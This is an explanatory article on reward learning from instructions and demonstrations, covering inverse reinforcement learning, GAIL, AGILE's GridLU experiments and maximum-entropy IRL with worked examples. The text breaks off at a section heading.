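# Learning Rewards from Instructions and Demonstrations

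## How an instruction can become a reward

Reward learning from instructions is a branch of machine learning that trains agents, such as robots or simulated characters, to do what people ask for in words. Its methods use examples of completed tasks to learn a function that scores how well a situation fits an instruction. The agent then practises until it reliably reaches situations with high scores. The field combines reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error to increase a numerical reward, with imitation learning, in which it learns from the behaviour of someone who already knows the task. Researchers turned to it because writing the scoring function by hand is hard, even for simple instructions.

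*Learning to Understand Goal Specifications by Modelling Reward* (Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues, 2018) gives the example instruction "build an L-like shape from red blocks" and shows four arrangements that satisfy it. The L's position and orientation vary, and irrelevant blue blocks lie scattered around it. A person sees at once that all four count. To reward an agent for building an L, a programmer must write a test that accepts these four and every other valid arrangement, and that rejects a red L with a missing corner or a blue L among loose red blocks.

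Many different arrangements can satisfy the same instruction. The world in these experiments is a grid of five by five cells, and one of the shapes the agent had to build was a square of four blocks. The square fits on the grid in 16 places and can be any of three colours. The agent can stand in any of the 25 cells, and four more blocks, in either of the other two colours, can occupy the remaining 21 cells in 5,985 ways. Together, these choices give 14,364,000 finished situations for a single word. Instead of listing them all, a programmer can write a few lines of code that look for a square and ignore everything else. But every new word needs its own code, and somebody has to decide each time what to ignore.

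### States, actions and rewards

The *instruction* describes what the agent should bring about. A *state* is a complete description of the world at one moment, including where each block lies and where the agent is. A state that satisfies the instruction is a *goal state*, and the L-shape has many. At each step the agent chooses an *action*. In the block world it can move one cell in any of four directions, pick up or drop a block, or do nothing. The agent's *policy* is the rule it uses to choose actions. The policy is now usually a neural network that takes in the state and the instruction and outputs a probability for each action.

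The *reward* is a number that the agent receives after each step. For the L it could be 1 whenever the red blocks form an L and 0 otherwise. The agent's aim is to make the sum of its rewards large, with later rewards counting for less:

r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

Here r₁ is the reward after the first step, r₂ is the reward after the second, and γ is the *discount*, a number below 1. Bahdanau and colleagues set it to 0.99, so a reward that arrives thirty steps later counts for about three quarters as much. An agent therefore gets a larger sum if it finishes the L sooner. Reinforcement learning searches for the policy with the highest expected sum. The agent acts, collects rewards, and adjusts its policy to make the choices that led to reward more likely.

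*Accurately and Efficiently Interpreting Human-Robot Instructions of Varying Granularities* (Arumugam, Karamcheti and colleagues, 2017) defines a Markov decision process as the states, the actions, the probabilities with which an action leads from one state to the next, the reward and the discount. This definition has no separate term for language. An instruction selects the reward, and something has to compute that reward for each state. For example, the same arrangement of blocks earns 1 under "build an L" and 0 under "build a square".

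### Programming, copying, or learning the reward

One option is for a programmer to write the check. A reward computed this way is a *ground-truth reward*, and where one exists, researchers can measure other methods against it. But covering a whole language requires what Bahdanau and colleagues call a full interpreter, which can evaluate any admissible instruction against any state of the world. They consider writing one laborious at best. Because unrestricted natural language is ambiguous, they think an interpreter for it would require solving fundamental problems of language understanding.

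Even the researchers' own small experiment required an arbitrary choice about whether "above" covers every position further up the grid, even one on the far side, or only the neighbouring cell. They chose the neighbouring cell and wrote the ground-truth reward to match. The check also needs the exact position of every object. A simulator can supply that, but a robot in a kitchen has only its camera images.

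An agent can learn by copying, without a reward. A person performs the task while a computer records the states and actions, which gives a *demonstration*. In *behavioural cloning*, the designer then trains a policy to predict the recorded action from the recorded state, as one would train any classifier. This has the advantage of needing no trial and error, but its errors compound, as Ho and Ermon (2016) explain in *Generative Adversarial Imitation Learning*. A small mistake takes the agent to a state slightly unlike those in the demonstrations, where its next prediction is worse, so it drifts further from them. Cloning therefore tends to need a lot of data.

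How well behavioral cloning works depends on the task. Ho and Ermon tested it on nine simulated control problems. With a humanoid body, it never exceeded 60% of the expert's performance, even with the largest set of demonstrations. On a task called Reacher, it performed excellently and needed fewer demonstrations than the method they proposed.

Copying also requires actions that the agent can copy. Bahdanau and colleagues point out that earlier systems trained on complete demonstrations assumed that the demonstrator and the agent move the same way. If a person arranges the blocks into an L by hand and the agent is a cursor on a grid, the agent can still learn from the finished L, but it can't copy the hand movements.

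The remaining option is to learn the reward. People supply instructions together with situations or demonstrations that satisfy them, and a neural network, the *reward model*, learns to score new situations against new instructions. Reinforcement learning then uses the model's score in place of the programmed check, so nobody has to define an L. However, the agent must learn by trial and error, which cloning avoids, and the reward it learns from may be wrong. *False positives*, rewards for situations that do not satisfy the instruction, are a particular problem. If the model also rewards T-shapes, and a T is easier to build than an L, training will tend to produce an agent that builds Ts.

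### What to do and how to do it

The main argument for learning a reward, rather than training a policy directly from demonstrations, concerns places that the demonstrations did not cover. *From Language to Goals* (Fu, Korattikara and colleagues, 2019) illustrates it with an agent in a house and the command "go to the fruit bowl". A workable reward for this command is a fruit-bowl detector, which gives a high score when the agent's camera shows a fruit bowl. The same detector works in every house, but the route to the bowl differs, so a policy that maps the command straight to movements has to produce a new plan for each floor layout, including layouts that were not in its training data. The policy must interpret the words and solve the navigation problem together, and it fails if it gets either wrong.

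This idea predates its use with neural networks. The Gradient's *Learning from humans*, an introductory article on inferring rewards from behaviour, quotes the computer scientists Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell, who called the reward function the "most succinct, robust, and transferable definition of the task". Bahdanau and colleagues trained a reward model to learn "what" an instruction requires and a policy to learn "how" to achieve it, and they expected the "what" to generalise more strongly.

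Much of the research since 2018 in effect tests the hypothesis that *knowledge of what an instruction requires carries over to new places and conditions better than knowledge of the actions that achieve it*. Suppose a reward model is trained in some houses, frozen, and then used to train a new policy in an unfamiliar house, a step known as *re-optimisation*. If the hypothesis is right, the new policy should do better there than one that learned to follow instructions in the old houses and gets no further training.

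The prediction could easily fail. The detector has to generalise too, and it may not. A network trained to recognise fruit bowls in a few dozen kitchens may respond to worktops instead. The agent also has to find the reward. A detector that responds only near the bowl gives no guidance to a robot that starts in the bedroom, and the robot may never reach the bowl by moving at random.

Somebody also has to allow the practice. Fu and colleagues concede that a ready-made policy may be the better choice where time or safety rules out training in the new environment. This matters when comparing the two approaches, because practice in the new house is an advantage that the ready-made policy does not get.

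Some instructions specify how to do a task. "Turn left, walk down the hallway, go through the door" prescribes a route, but a detector for the final position would also accept any other route that ends in the same place. Fu and colleagues excluded such commands from their experiments on the grounds that they remove the planning problem. The hypothesis is therefore about instructions that name an outcome.

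### Inferring a reward from behaviour

*Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) is one way to learn a reward from demonstrations. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts from a reward and looks for good behaviour, whereas IRL assumes that observed behaviour is good and looks for a reward that would explain it. Ng and Russell's *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* (2000) defines the problem as extracting a reward function from observed, optimal behaviour. A driver, for example, balances several aims at once. Abbeel and Ng's *Apprenticeship Learning by Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2004) notes that the exact trade-off is difficult to write down, although an expert can demonstrate it. The paper treats the reward as a weighted sum of known features of the situation, so the algorithm only has to learn the weights.

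A typical IRL algorithm starts with a guess at the reward, finds the best policy under that guess, and compares the policy with the demonstrations. It then raises the reward in states the expert visits more often than the policy, lowers it in states the policy visits more often, and repeats the process. Compounding errors are much less of a problem than in cloning because the algorithm compares whole courses of behaviour rather than single steps. However, it requires a lot of computation, since every round includes a complete reinforcement learning problem.

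Demonstrations also leave the reward ambiguous, and more computing power doesn't fix this. Suppose the expert walks into the kitchen and stops beside the fruit bowl. A reward for being near the bowl, near the table under it, or on that particular tile would explain this. So would a reward of zero everywhere, because it makes all behaviour equally good. Demonstrations in more houses rule out some of these candidates, and the words "fruit bowl" help to choose among the rest, but the ambiguity is deep enough that researchers have developed a body of proofs about it.

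Ho and Ermon asked why one should recover a reward if the goal is only to imitate the expert. They showed that running IRL and then training a policy on the resulting reward amounts to finding a policy that visits the same states, and takes the same actions in them, about as often as the expert does. Their method, *generative adversarial imitation learning* (GAIL), trains a policy to match the expert in this way directly. It borrows its mechanism from generative adversarial networks, which produce realistic images by training a generator against a classifier.

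*An Introduction to Deep Reinforcement and Imitation Learning* (2025) describes the training as two alternating steps. In the first, the policy stays fixed while a classifier, called the discriminator, learns to distinguish the expert's recorded behaviour from the agent's. In the second, the discriminator stays fixed and its output serves as the reward, so the agent gets more reward for behaviour that the discriminator rates as more expert-like. As the agent improves, the classification gets harder, until ideally the two kinds of behaviour are indistinguishable.

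On the harder physical simulations, GAIL almost always reached at least 70% of the expert's performance, and with the humanoid body it matched the expert at every number of demonstrations that Ho and Ermon tried. It needed few demonstrations, but it took about as many trials as training the experts on the true reward.

GAIL's discriminator learns to distinguish the expert's behaviour from the agent's, which is different from detecting whether an instruction has been carried out. Once the agent behaves exactly like the expert, the best possible discriminator gives everything the same score, so it cannot serve as a reward for training another agent. Fu and colleagues accordingly warn that such a discriminator is not guaranteed to produce expert-like behaviour when someone re-optimises it in a new environment. GAIL is designed to produce a policy, so anyone who wants a reusable reward has to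 modify the method.

### Instructions before neural reward models

The best-known early program that followed English instructions is SHRDLU, which Winograd (1971) described in *Procedures as a Representation for Data in a Computer Program for Understanding Natural Language*. It carried out typed commands in a simulated world of toy blocks, answered questions about what it had done, and asked for clarification when it could not resolve a phrase. It relied on a detailed model of that small world, which Winograd had supplied. A programmed reward requires the same kind of hand-built interpreter. Later researchers tried to learn the interpretation from data, using *semantic parsers*, programs that translate sentences into a formal language. *Learning to Parse Natural Language Commands* trained a parser on pairs of English commands and expressions in a robot control language, and applied it to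 route instructions in buildings. Chen and Mooney's system, in *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Navigation Instructions from Observations*, learned to produce formal plans without such pairs, by observing how people followed directions. Both systems produced step-by-step descriptions of what to do.

MacGlashan, Babes-Vroman and colleagues (2015), in *Grounding English Commands to Reward Functions*, translated commands into rewards instead, because a sequence of actions often fits only one situation. Fu's team later gave the same reason. *Training an Agent to Ground Commands with Reward and Punishment*, by MacGlashan, Littman and colleagues, describes the formal language for a simulated home. A designer defines a small set of possible tasks, such as taking an object to a room, without specifying which object or room. The reward is 1 if the object is in the room and 0 otherwise. The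 command "take the yellow chair to the red room" selects this task and adds the conditions that the object is yellow and the room is red. A statistical model built for translating between human languages matches the command to the task and conditions, with the formal description in place of the foreign language.

The blanks let the same reward be used in new environments. Arumugam and colleagues explain that if a system learns to connect "the blue room" with room number 1, the command fails when the blue and green rooms swap places. If it instead learns the condition "the room that is blue", a separate program can find the matching room in each new building. MacGlashan and colleagues reported that their learned model worked in new environments and even on a robot with different actions from those in training. This was early support for the "what" hypothesis, though under favourable circumstances.

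The translation could be crude. *Learning to Interpret Natural Language Instructions* (Babeş-Vroman, MacGlashan and colleagues, 2012) describes a preliminary system that combined IRL with simple word counts. It was trained on six sentences for two tasks: going to the green room, and taking a star-shaped toy there. The system handled "Go to green room" correctly. Given "Go with the star to green", it rated the words about 25 times more probable under the task of just going to the green room, largely because of the word "go", and left the star behind.

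Better language models could fix that sort of error, and Arumugam and colleagues found that neural networks inferred the intended reward more accurately than the older translation model. The formal language was a larger limitation. A programmer had to specify in advance that the world contains objects and rooms, that objects have colours, and that "in the room" is a condition to check, and the system needed each object's position and colour to check such conditions. "Build an L-like shape" could not be translated until a programmer added a test for Ls. Bahdanau and colleagues and, at about the same time, Fu and colleagues dropped the formal reward language and trained neural networks to score images against instructions.

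## AGILE: learning from example goal states

Bahdanau and colleagues' method, AGILE (Adversarial Goal-Induced Learning from Examples), trains a reward model and a policy at the same time. It trains them using a set of instructions and, for each one, some examples of situations that satisfy it. For "build an L-like shape from red blocks", the examples would be pictures of finished Ls.

Bahdanau, Hill and colleagues first presented the method in a May 2018 workshop paper, *Jointly Learning "What" and "How" from Instructions and Goal-States*. They followed it that year with a longer account, *Learning to Follow Language Instructions with Adversarial Reward Induction*, and published the final version at the ICLR conference in 2019. Across these versions, they renamed the network that scores states from "discriminator", the term used in GAIL, to "reward model".

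### Two networks with opposing objectives

The reward model takes an instruction c and a state s, which here is an image of the grid. It outputs D(c, s), an estimate of the probability that s is a goal state for c. The policy network takes the same two inputs.

At each step the agent receives a reward of 1 if D(c, s) is above 0.5, and 0 otherwise. Training looks for the policy that maximises the expected value of

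Σ γᵗ⁻¹ · [D(c, sₜ) > 0.5] + αH

The bracket equals 1 when the inequality inside it holds and 0 otherwise. H is the policy's entropy, which measures how evenly the policy spreads probability over the available actions. The entropy term has a small weight, α (0.01), and discourages the policy from settling on one course of action too early. The agent receives the reward at every step, not just once on completion, so it does best by finishing the L quickly and then leaving it alone until the episode ends.

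The reward model needs positive and negative examples. The positives are the pairs that people supplied. The negatives are the agent's own states: a buffer stores the most recent 100,000 of them, each with the instruction the agent was following at the time, and training treats each one as a failure to carry out that instruction. The reward model minimises the cross-entropy loss

L = (average over the buffer of −log(1 − D(c, s))) + (average over the examples of −log D(c, g))

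where g is an example goal state. An example that scores 0.9 adds about 0.1 to its average, and an example that scores 0.1 adds 2.3. For the agent's states it is the other way round.

The two objectives work against each other. The policy moves towards states that score above 0.5, while the reward model's training lowers the scores of the states the policy visits. If T-shapes wrongly earn a reward for a while, the agent builds them, they enter the buffer as negatives, and their scores fall. By exploiting a false positive, the policy therefore generates the data that corrects it. A reward model trained beforehand and then frozen is not corrected this way.

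### Correct states with the wrong label

The same mechanism also penalises success, because when the agent builds a proper L, that state enters the buffer as a negative too. This hardly matters at first, since an untrained agent almost never completes a task. But suppose the agent learns to complete the L by step 10 of a 30-step episode and then waits. Two thirds of the states in that episode are then goal states, all labelled as negatives. Bahdanau's team calls these mislabelled states *false negatives*.

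The loss function shows how much damage they can do. Take a single state and a single instruction. Let p be the state's share of the example goal states for that instruction, and q its share of the agent's states. The state contributes −p log D − q log(1 − D) to the loss, and this is smallest when

D = p / (p + q)

So the ideal score is above 0.5 only while the state is more common among the examples than in the agent's experience. Suppose the examples show the L in ten places equally often, so p = 0.1 for each. If the agent always builds its L in the same corner and spends two thirds of its time in that finished state, then q = 0.67. The ideal score is about 0.13, and the agent gets no reward for a correct L. A real network gives similar states similar scores, so it can't fit this formula separately for each state, but training pushes it in that direction.

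Żołna, Saharia and colleagues, including Bahdanau, measured the harm directly in *Combating False Negatives in Adversarial Imitation Learning* (2020). They used BabyAI, another grid world, in which the agent sees only the cells in front of it. They adapted GAIL to instructions and compared it with a version that used the environment's true reward only to remove the agent's successful episodes from the negatives. The agent never received that reward.

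With about 2,000 demonstrations of instructions such as "go to the yellow key", ordinary GAIL succeeded 52.3% of the time. Removing the mislabelled successes raised this to 99.5%. With 125,000 demonstrations, the rates were 98.7% and 99.7%, so the wrong labels reduced success much more when there were few examples.

That filter is only a diagnostic, since anyone who has the true reward doesn't need to learn one. AGILE instead filters with the reward model's own scores, D(c, s). Before each update, it ranks a sample of the agent's states by score, discards the highest-scoring ones as probable successes, and uses the rest as negatives. The fraction it keeps is ρ, the *anticipated negative rate*.

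Setting ρ to 25% means assuming that up to three quarters of the agent's states already satisfy the instruction. This is about right for an agent that finishes by step 8 of 30 and then waits. Early in training, that estimate is far too high, and most of the states the filter discards are genuine failures.

The filter is also least useful where the reward model is most wrong. If T-shapes score 0.95, they rank among the presumed successes and drop out of the update, so nothing lowers their score. The correction starts only once Ts make up more than three quarters of the sample, so that some of them stay in the update. Bahdanau and colleagues warn that too small a ρ may remove the most informative negatives, and they recommend tuning it for each task. But tuning requires a measure of true success, which is awkward for a method intended for tasks without a programmed check.

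Żołna and colleagues call this filter a heuristic. They instead create negative examples by pairing a trajectory with a different instruction, so they don't have to guess how often the agent succeeds.

Xu and Denil (2019), in *Positive-Unlabeled Reward Learning*, object to the labels themselves. An agent's states are a mixture of successes and failures, so they argue that training should treat them as unlabelled. Their loss is

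η·L⁺(examples) + max(−β, L⁻(agent) − η·L⁻(examples))

L⁺ is the average loss when the label is "success", L⁻ is the average loss when the label is "failure", and η is the share of successes among the agent's states. L⁻(agent) is too large because it counts the agent's successes as failures. If those successes resemble the examples, η·L⁻(examples) estimates the excess, and subtracting it leaves the loss on the agent's actual failures. The true loss on those failures can't be negative, so the max, with a small slack β, stops a flexible network from pushing the estimate far below zero.

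Someone still has to supply η, which plays much the same role as 1 − ρ in AGILE. The subtraction has the advantage of working on averages. It doesn't drop any state just for scoring highly, so a high-scoring T still counts as evidence against the reward model. However, the correction assumes that the agent's successes are distributed like the examples, which would be false for an agent that always builds in one corner.

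### One round of training

AGILE runs 16 workers in parallel. One trains the reward model and 15 train the policy. With a batch size of 256 and ρ at 25%, a round for the reward model's worker goes as follows:

1. It draws an instruction and a starting arrangement of blocks.
2. It runs the current policy for 15 steps, which is half an episode, and adds the resulting states to the buffer along with the instruction.
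3. It draws 128 example goal states with their instructions, and 512 of the agent's states from the buffer.
4. It scores the 512 states and discards the 384 with the highest scores, which leaves 128.
5. It updates the reward model once, using the cross-entropy loss on the 256 remaining pairs.

Meanwhile, the other workers also act for 15 steps at a time. They score each state they reach, convert the score to a reward of 1 or 0, and update the policy with A3C (asynchronous advantage actor-critic), a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. A3C predicts how much reward will follow each state and makes actions more likely when they do better than predicted. All workers share the same two networks. Capping the size of the reward model's weights after every update also proved crucial.

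The published pseudocode for AGILE has a misprint in step 3, where the number of states to draw is given as BS/(2(1 − ρ)), with BS the batch size. With these settings, that is about 171 states, and keeping a quarter of them leaves 43, but the next part of the pseudocode requires 128. The correct expression is BS/(2ρ), which gives 512. The two formulas agree only when ρ is 50%.

AGILE owes a good deal to GAIL, the adversarial method of Ho and Ermon, but differs from it in several ways:

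| | GAIL | AGILE |
| --- | --- | --- |
| What people supply | Demonstrations, with states and actions | Instructions, each with example goal states |
| What the network scores | A state and an action | A state and an instruction |
| Reward per step | Rises continuously as the behaviour looks more like the expert's | 1 if the score is above 0.5, otherwise 0 |
| Agent data used as negatives | All of it | The lowest-scoring share ρ |
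| Intended result | A policy | A policy and a reusable reward model |

It is unclear how much the all-or-nothing reward contributes. In an early draft, Bahdanau and colleagues argued that it was better than a "GAIL-style" reward of log D(c, s). They later withdrew the comparison in an appendix because they had translated GAIL incorrectly. GAIL gives high scores to the agent's behaviour and minimises a cost, while AGILE gives high scores to the examples and maximises a reward, so the correct equivalent is −log(1 − D(c, s)). They hadn't tried that version but expected it to work.

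Learning from goal states also limits which instructions AGILE can handle, because its reward model takes one image at a time as input. Żołna and colleagues give the example "pick up a box in front of you", where "in front" refers to the agent's position at the start. The final image can't show whether the agent picked up the right box, so their reward model uses the whole trajectory. AGILE's examples also contain no actions or intermediate states, so they give the agent no hints about how to reach the goal. AGILE is therefore evidence about learning a reward from finished results rather than from demonstrations.

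### Placing blocks next to each other

The five-by-five block world in these experiments is called GridLU (Grid Language Understanding), a name that alludes to SHRDLU. Blocks come in three shapes and three colours, and both networks see the grid as an image of 56 by 56 pixels. In the main task, *GridLU-Relations*, the agent has to bring about a spatial relation. A typical instruction is

NorthFrom(Color('red', Shape('circle', SCENE)), Color('blue', Shape('square', SCENE)))

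which means "put a red circle directly above a blue square". The instructions come from a formal grammar and contain none of the synonyms, vague words or varied phrasings of ordinary English. The only thing left for the reward model to work out is what each symbol refers to.

A block can be described by shape, by colour, or by both, for a total of 15 descriptions. An instruction can relate the agent to a block in any of five ways, with the agent on either side of the expression, which gives 150 instructions. Another 840 relate two differently described blocks, bringing the total to 990. Each scene contains the blocks that the instruction mentions and one more as a distraction.

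The team had programmed a ground-truth reward for this task, so they could compare AGILE with agents that received it. Each agent trained for 500 million steps, and the results are averages over five runs. AGILE reached a success rate of 99.5% and learned the task more easily than plain A3C did with the ground-truth reward. The best ground-truth agent reached 99.9%. It was also trained on reward prediction, in which it replayed earlier states and predicted whether a reward was about to follow.

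A learned reward can therefore be nearly as good as a programmed one, at least when the examples are plentiful and free of errors. AGILE succeeded in more than half of the episodes with 8,000 examples, or roughly eight per instruction, but needed about 130,000, or around 130 per instruction, to reach its best performance. A simulator can produce that many automatically, but labelling that many photographs by hand would be a lot of work.

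The grammar of the instructions is also built into AGILE's default networks, so they don't have to learn how the parts of an instruction fit together. The networks consist of 12 small modules, one for each colour, shape and relation and one for the agent. For every instruction, the program connects the modules in the order the expression gives. In the example above, the "circle" module feeds the "red" module, the "square" module feeds the "blue" module, and both results go to "NorthFrom".

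AGILE doesn't depend on a built-in parser. Success fell only to 97.5% when the modules were replaced with a general-purpose network that reads the instruction as a plain sequence of symbols.

The team also withheld 10% of the instructions from training, and AGILE did as well on these as on the rest, which shows that the networks had not just memorised the training instructions. However, the withheld instructions were new combinations of familiar symbols. An agent never trained on the instruction about the red circle and the blue square would still have seen "red", "circle" and "NorthFrom" in hundreds of others.

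Every instruction in the grammar also has an equivalent that describes the same situations. For example, "the red circle is north of the blue square" is equivalent to "the blue square is south of the red circle". If the team chose the withheld instructions at random, about nine in ten had an equivalent in the training set, so the agent had already practised reaching the same goal states under another description. The result is good evidence that the agent can recombine known symbols, but it doesn't test unfamiliar words.

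### Reward errors during training

The team had a ground-truth reward, so they could track the reward model's mistakes during training. With ρ at 25%, the model's accuracy peaked at 99.5%. False negatives, where the model withheld a reward the agent had earned, stayed below 3% throughout. False positives were far more common during the first 20 million steps, at 20–50% depending on ρ.

Bahdanau and colleagues suggest that these early mistakes helped. With a ground-truth reward, an untrained agent gets nothing until it happens to reach an exact goal state. A lenient reward model also rewards near misses, then becomes stricter as the agent's failures accumulate in the buffer. The agent would then be following a *curriculum*, a series of tasks that starts easy and gets harder. This hypothesis would explain how a learned reward could train an agent faster than the true one. One could test it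 by adding similar false positives to the ground-truth reward, removing them gradually, and seeing whether plain A3C learns faster.

The false positives were harmless only because they went away, which depended on ρ. With larger values of ρ, the reward model improved faster at first, as one would expect when the filter discards fewer genuine failures, but performance began to deteriorate after 100 to 200 million steps. With ρ at 25%, performance stayed stable.

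The errors that increased in those runs were false positives, even though one would expect a reward model trained on correct states labelled as failures to become too strict. Żołna and colleagues' analysis suggests a reason. Once the agent succeeds about as well as the examples, the network can distinguish the agent's states from the examples only by incidental features. Its scores then depend less and less on the instruction, and some failures will score highly by accident.

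Reward models that train alongside a policy still cause problems in robotics, though not always through the same labels. In *Keep or Roll Back?*, Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026) studied simulated robot arms that repeatedly collect new episodes and retrain on the ones a classifier accepts as successful. The loop also retrains the classifier on its own labels, so its mistakes can feed back into its training. In one round, the classifier accepted 65 of 196 failures. AGILE avoids this particular loop because it never labels the agent's states as successes.

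The alternative is to train the classifier before the policy. In *PAKT* (2026), which covers robot tasks such as inserting memory modules, a person collects about 1,500 positive and 3,000 negative images for each task, and the classifier stays frozen while the policy trains. The negatives deliberately include near misses, such as a module that is only partly inserted or touches the wrong slot. AGILE gets near misses from the agent without anyone collecting them, as long as the filter doesn't discard them. A frozen classifier avoids the labelling problem, but someone has to anticipate the mistakes the agent will make.

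### Changing the physics

The GridLU experiments included an early test of whether knowing what an instruction requires transfers better than knowing how to carry it out. The team trained AGILE as usual, then changed the world so that red squares could no longer move. Almost every instruction was still achievable, but some now required different actions. For example, to get a red square above a blue circle, the agent had to bring the circle to the square.

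The policy's success rate fell from 98% to 52% on instructions that mention a red square. The team then froze the reward model and trained the policy further under the new rules, using the frozen model's scores as the only reward. The success rate rose to 69.3% without anyone supplying new examples or programming a new check.

The policy improved as predicted, but it recovered only a little over a third of the performance it had lost. The shortfall could come from errors in the reward model or from the difficulty of unlearning old behaviour, and we can't tell which from the 69.3% alone. Training the policy for equally long on the ground-truth reward instead would show how much of the shortfall came from the reward model.

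The test was also easy for the reward model. An immovable red square looks exactly like a movable one, and the goal states were the same as before, so what the model had to recognize had hardly changed. The agent had to find new ways to reach those states. In the fruit bowl example, this is like blocking a corridor in a house where the detector already works. The experiment doesn't test the equivalent of moving the detector to a new house.

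### Building shapes without a programmed reward

The learned reward was unnecessary in GridLU-Relations, since a programmed one existed. *GridLU-Arrangements* was closer to the intended use. The agent had to arrange four blocks into one of nine forms, such as a square, a line, a circle or a "snake". An instruction could also name one of three colours, giving 36 instructions. The team deliberately wrote no reward function and judged the results by eye.

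Half of the episodes began with four blocks of one colour. The other half began with eight, four in each of two colours, and the instruction specified which colour to use. The reward model learned from 100,000 example goal states out of about 390 million possible ones, or roughly 0.026%, which is lower than the "less than 0.3%" printed in the paper.

This tiny percentage makes the generalisation sound more impressive than it was. Most of the 390 million states differ only in where the agent and the four irrelevant blocks are. Ignoring those differences, the nine forms fit on the grid in 434 ways, or 1,302 counting the three colours. Each of these appeared about 77 times on average in the 100,000 examples, so they probably included every valid placement of every form, and the reward model had to learn to ignore everything else. A programmer would otherwise have to specify this by hand, but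 learning it took an average of nearly 2,800 examples per instruction.

A program generated the examples by drawing each form with random positions, rotations, reflections and colours. This program still defined the forms in code, but it generated examples of them rather than testing for them. Bahdanau and colleagues intended it to stand in for people who find or label suitable images.

The team trained ten policies, each with its own reward model, and chose the pair whose policy earned the most reward from its model. They then inspected the final states of 200 episodes and found that the agent had built the correct form in 58% of them. It succeeded 92% of the time with four blocks but only 24% with eight. In the failed episodes, it usually made progress towards the right form, but blocks of the other colour got in its way and it could not recover.

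That description suggests the policy was the main weakness. The reward model apparently favoured the right shapes, but the agent lacked the planning skills to clear a space for them. However, human judges assessed only the final arrangements, not the rewards, so this reward model has no accuracy figure to compare with the 99.5% from GridLU-Relations.

The selection method is a further reason for caution. Without a ground-truth reward, the team had little choice but to pick the policy and reward model with the highest learned reward out of ten pairs. A policy can score highly because it builds good shapes, or because its reward model gives high rewards to poor ones. Picking the highest score favours both kinds of policy, and only the human inspection afterwards could distinguish them.

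GridLU is designed so that its example goal states come from the same distribution as the states the agent encounters, so the two kinds of image differ only in how the blocks are arranged. Real images would differ in other ways too. If a robot learned to set tables from photographs of tables that people had set, the photographs would show the table from another angle and contain no robot arm. The reward model could then reduce its loss by giving a low score to any image with an arm in it, whatever is on the table.

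The team lists the change in perspective and the agent's visible body as problems to solve before AGILE could work in three-dimensional, first-person settings. Xu and Denil add that lighting can also reveal where an image came from. When Fu and colleagues ran AGILE as a baseline in a richer simulation of houses, it succeeded on only 18% of the tasks it had trained on.

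## Inverse reinforcement learning in simulated houses

Fu and colleagues built their simulated houses to test their method, *language-conditioned reward learning* (LC-RL), which they presented at the ICLR conference in 2019. LC-RL uses inverse reinforcement learning to learn a reward from complete demonstrations, whereas AGILE learns one from finished results.

### Fitting a reward to routes

People who demonstrate a task hesitate and take detours, so their behaviour is rarely optimal under any useful reward. *Maximum Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ziebart, Maas and colleagues, 2008) allowed for this by giving every possible route a probability instead of predicting a single best one.

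Their derivation starts with features that describe a route, such as the miles of motorway or the number of left turns. Let f(τ) be the features of route τ, and let f̄ be their average over the demonstrations. Many probability distributions over routes have this average. Ziebart and colleagues chose the one with the highest entropy, which spreads probability as evenly as the average allows, because a less even one would include preferences that the demonstrations don't support. To find it, one maximises

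−Σ P(τ) log P(τ)

subject to Σ P(τ) f(τ) = f̄ and Σ P(τ) = 1. Attaching a multiplier to each constraint (θ to the first, λ to the second) and setting the derivative with respect to P(τ) to zero gives

−log P(τ) − 1 + θ·f(τ) + λ = 0

and therefore

P(τ) = exp(r(τ)) / Z, where r(τ) = θ·f(τ)

Z is the sum of exp(r(τ)) over all routes, which makes the probabilities add up to 1. The multipliers θ act as reward weights. Routes with equal rewards are equally likely, and each extra unit of reward makes a route about 2.7 times as likely.

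Ziebart and colleagues used the model to learn the preferences of 25 taxi drivers in Pittsburgh from GPS records, with the same set of weights for every destination. For a given start and end, the model's most likely route overlapped with the driver's actual route for 78.8% of the distance on average, compared with 72.4% for a model that predicted the fastest route.

The formula is exact only when each action has only one possible outcome, as Gleave and Toyer (2022) explain in *A Primer on Maximum Causal Entropy Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. When outcomes depend on chance, the formula treats a lucky outcome as something the agent can choose, so a gamble may look attractive even when losing would be disastrous. Fu and colleagues adapted a version called maximum *causal* entropy, which handles chance correctly.

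Training looks for the reward that makes the demonstrations most probable. The log probability of a route is r(τ) − log Z. The first term grows when the demonstrated route earns more. But log Z grows when any route earns more, especially a route the model already considers likely, and the formula subtracts it. Taking the derivative with respect to the reward's parameters gives

gradient = Σ (ρ_demo(s, a) − ρ_model(s, a)) · ∇r(s, a)

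The sum runs over all states s and actions a. ρ_demo is how often the demonstrator takes action a in state s, ρ_model is how often an agent that is optimal for the current reward would do so, and ∇r is the change in parameters that raises the reward for that state and action. This is the usual IRL update, which raises the reward where the demonstrator goes and lowers it where the optimal agent would go. The updates stop once ρ_demo and ρ_model match.

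*Maximum Entropy Deep Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2015) replaces the weighted-sum reward with a neural network, trained using the same difference in visits. LC-RL adds a command to the network's input.

### An update by hand

Suppose a house has a kitchen, a bedroom and a bathroom, each one step from the hallway where the agent starts. The command is "go to the fruit bowl". The bowl is on a worktop in the kitchen, so every demonstration ends in the kitchen. To keep the arithmetic simple, let the reward for a room be the sum of the weights of the objects in it, with all weights starting at 0.

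At first every room has the same reward, so the model gives each room a 1/3 probability of being chosen. The demonstrator always chooses the kitchen. With a step size of 1, the weights of the bowl and the worktop therefore rise by 1 − 1/3 = 0.67, and those of the bed and the bath change by 0 − 1/3 = −0.33. The model's probability for the kitchen rises from 33% to 73%.

This update can't separate the bowl's reward from the worktop's, because the two were always together. A second house makes this possible, because its worktop is empty and the bowl is in the bedroom, next to the bed. With the weights learned so far, the model predicts that an agent will choose the kitchen 48% of the time, the bedroom 34% and the bathroom 18%, but the demonstrator always goes to the bedroom.

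| Object | Weight after first house | Change in second house | Weight after second house |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fruit bowl | 0.67 | +0.66 | 1.32 |
| Worktop | 0.67 | −0.48 | 0.19 |
| Bed | −0.33 | +0.66 | 0.32 |
| Bath | −0.33 | −0.18 | −0.51 |

The bowl now has by far the largest weight. The bed has wrongly gained some weight, but adding a third house with the bowl somewhere else would reduce it. LC-RL relies on this variety of houses to remove irrelevant details, whereas a successor, *Masked IRL* (2025), uses a language model to identify them.

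### Why training needs a map

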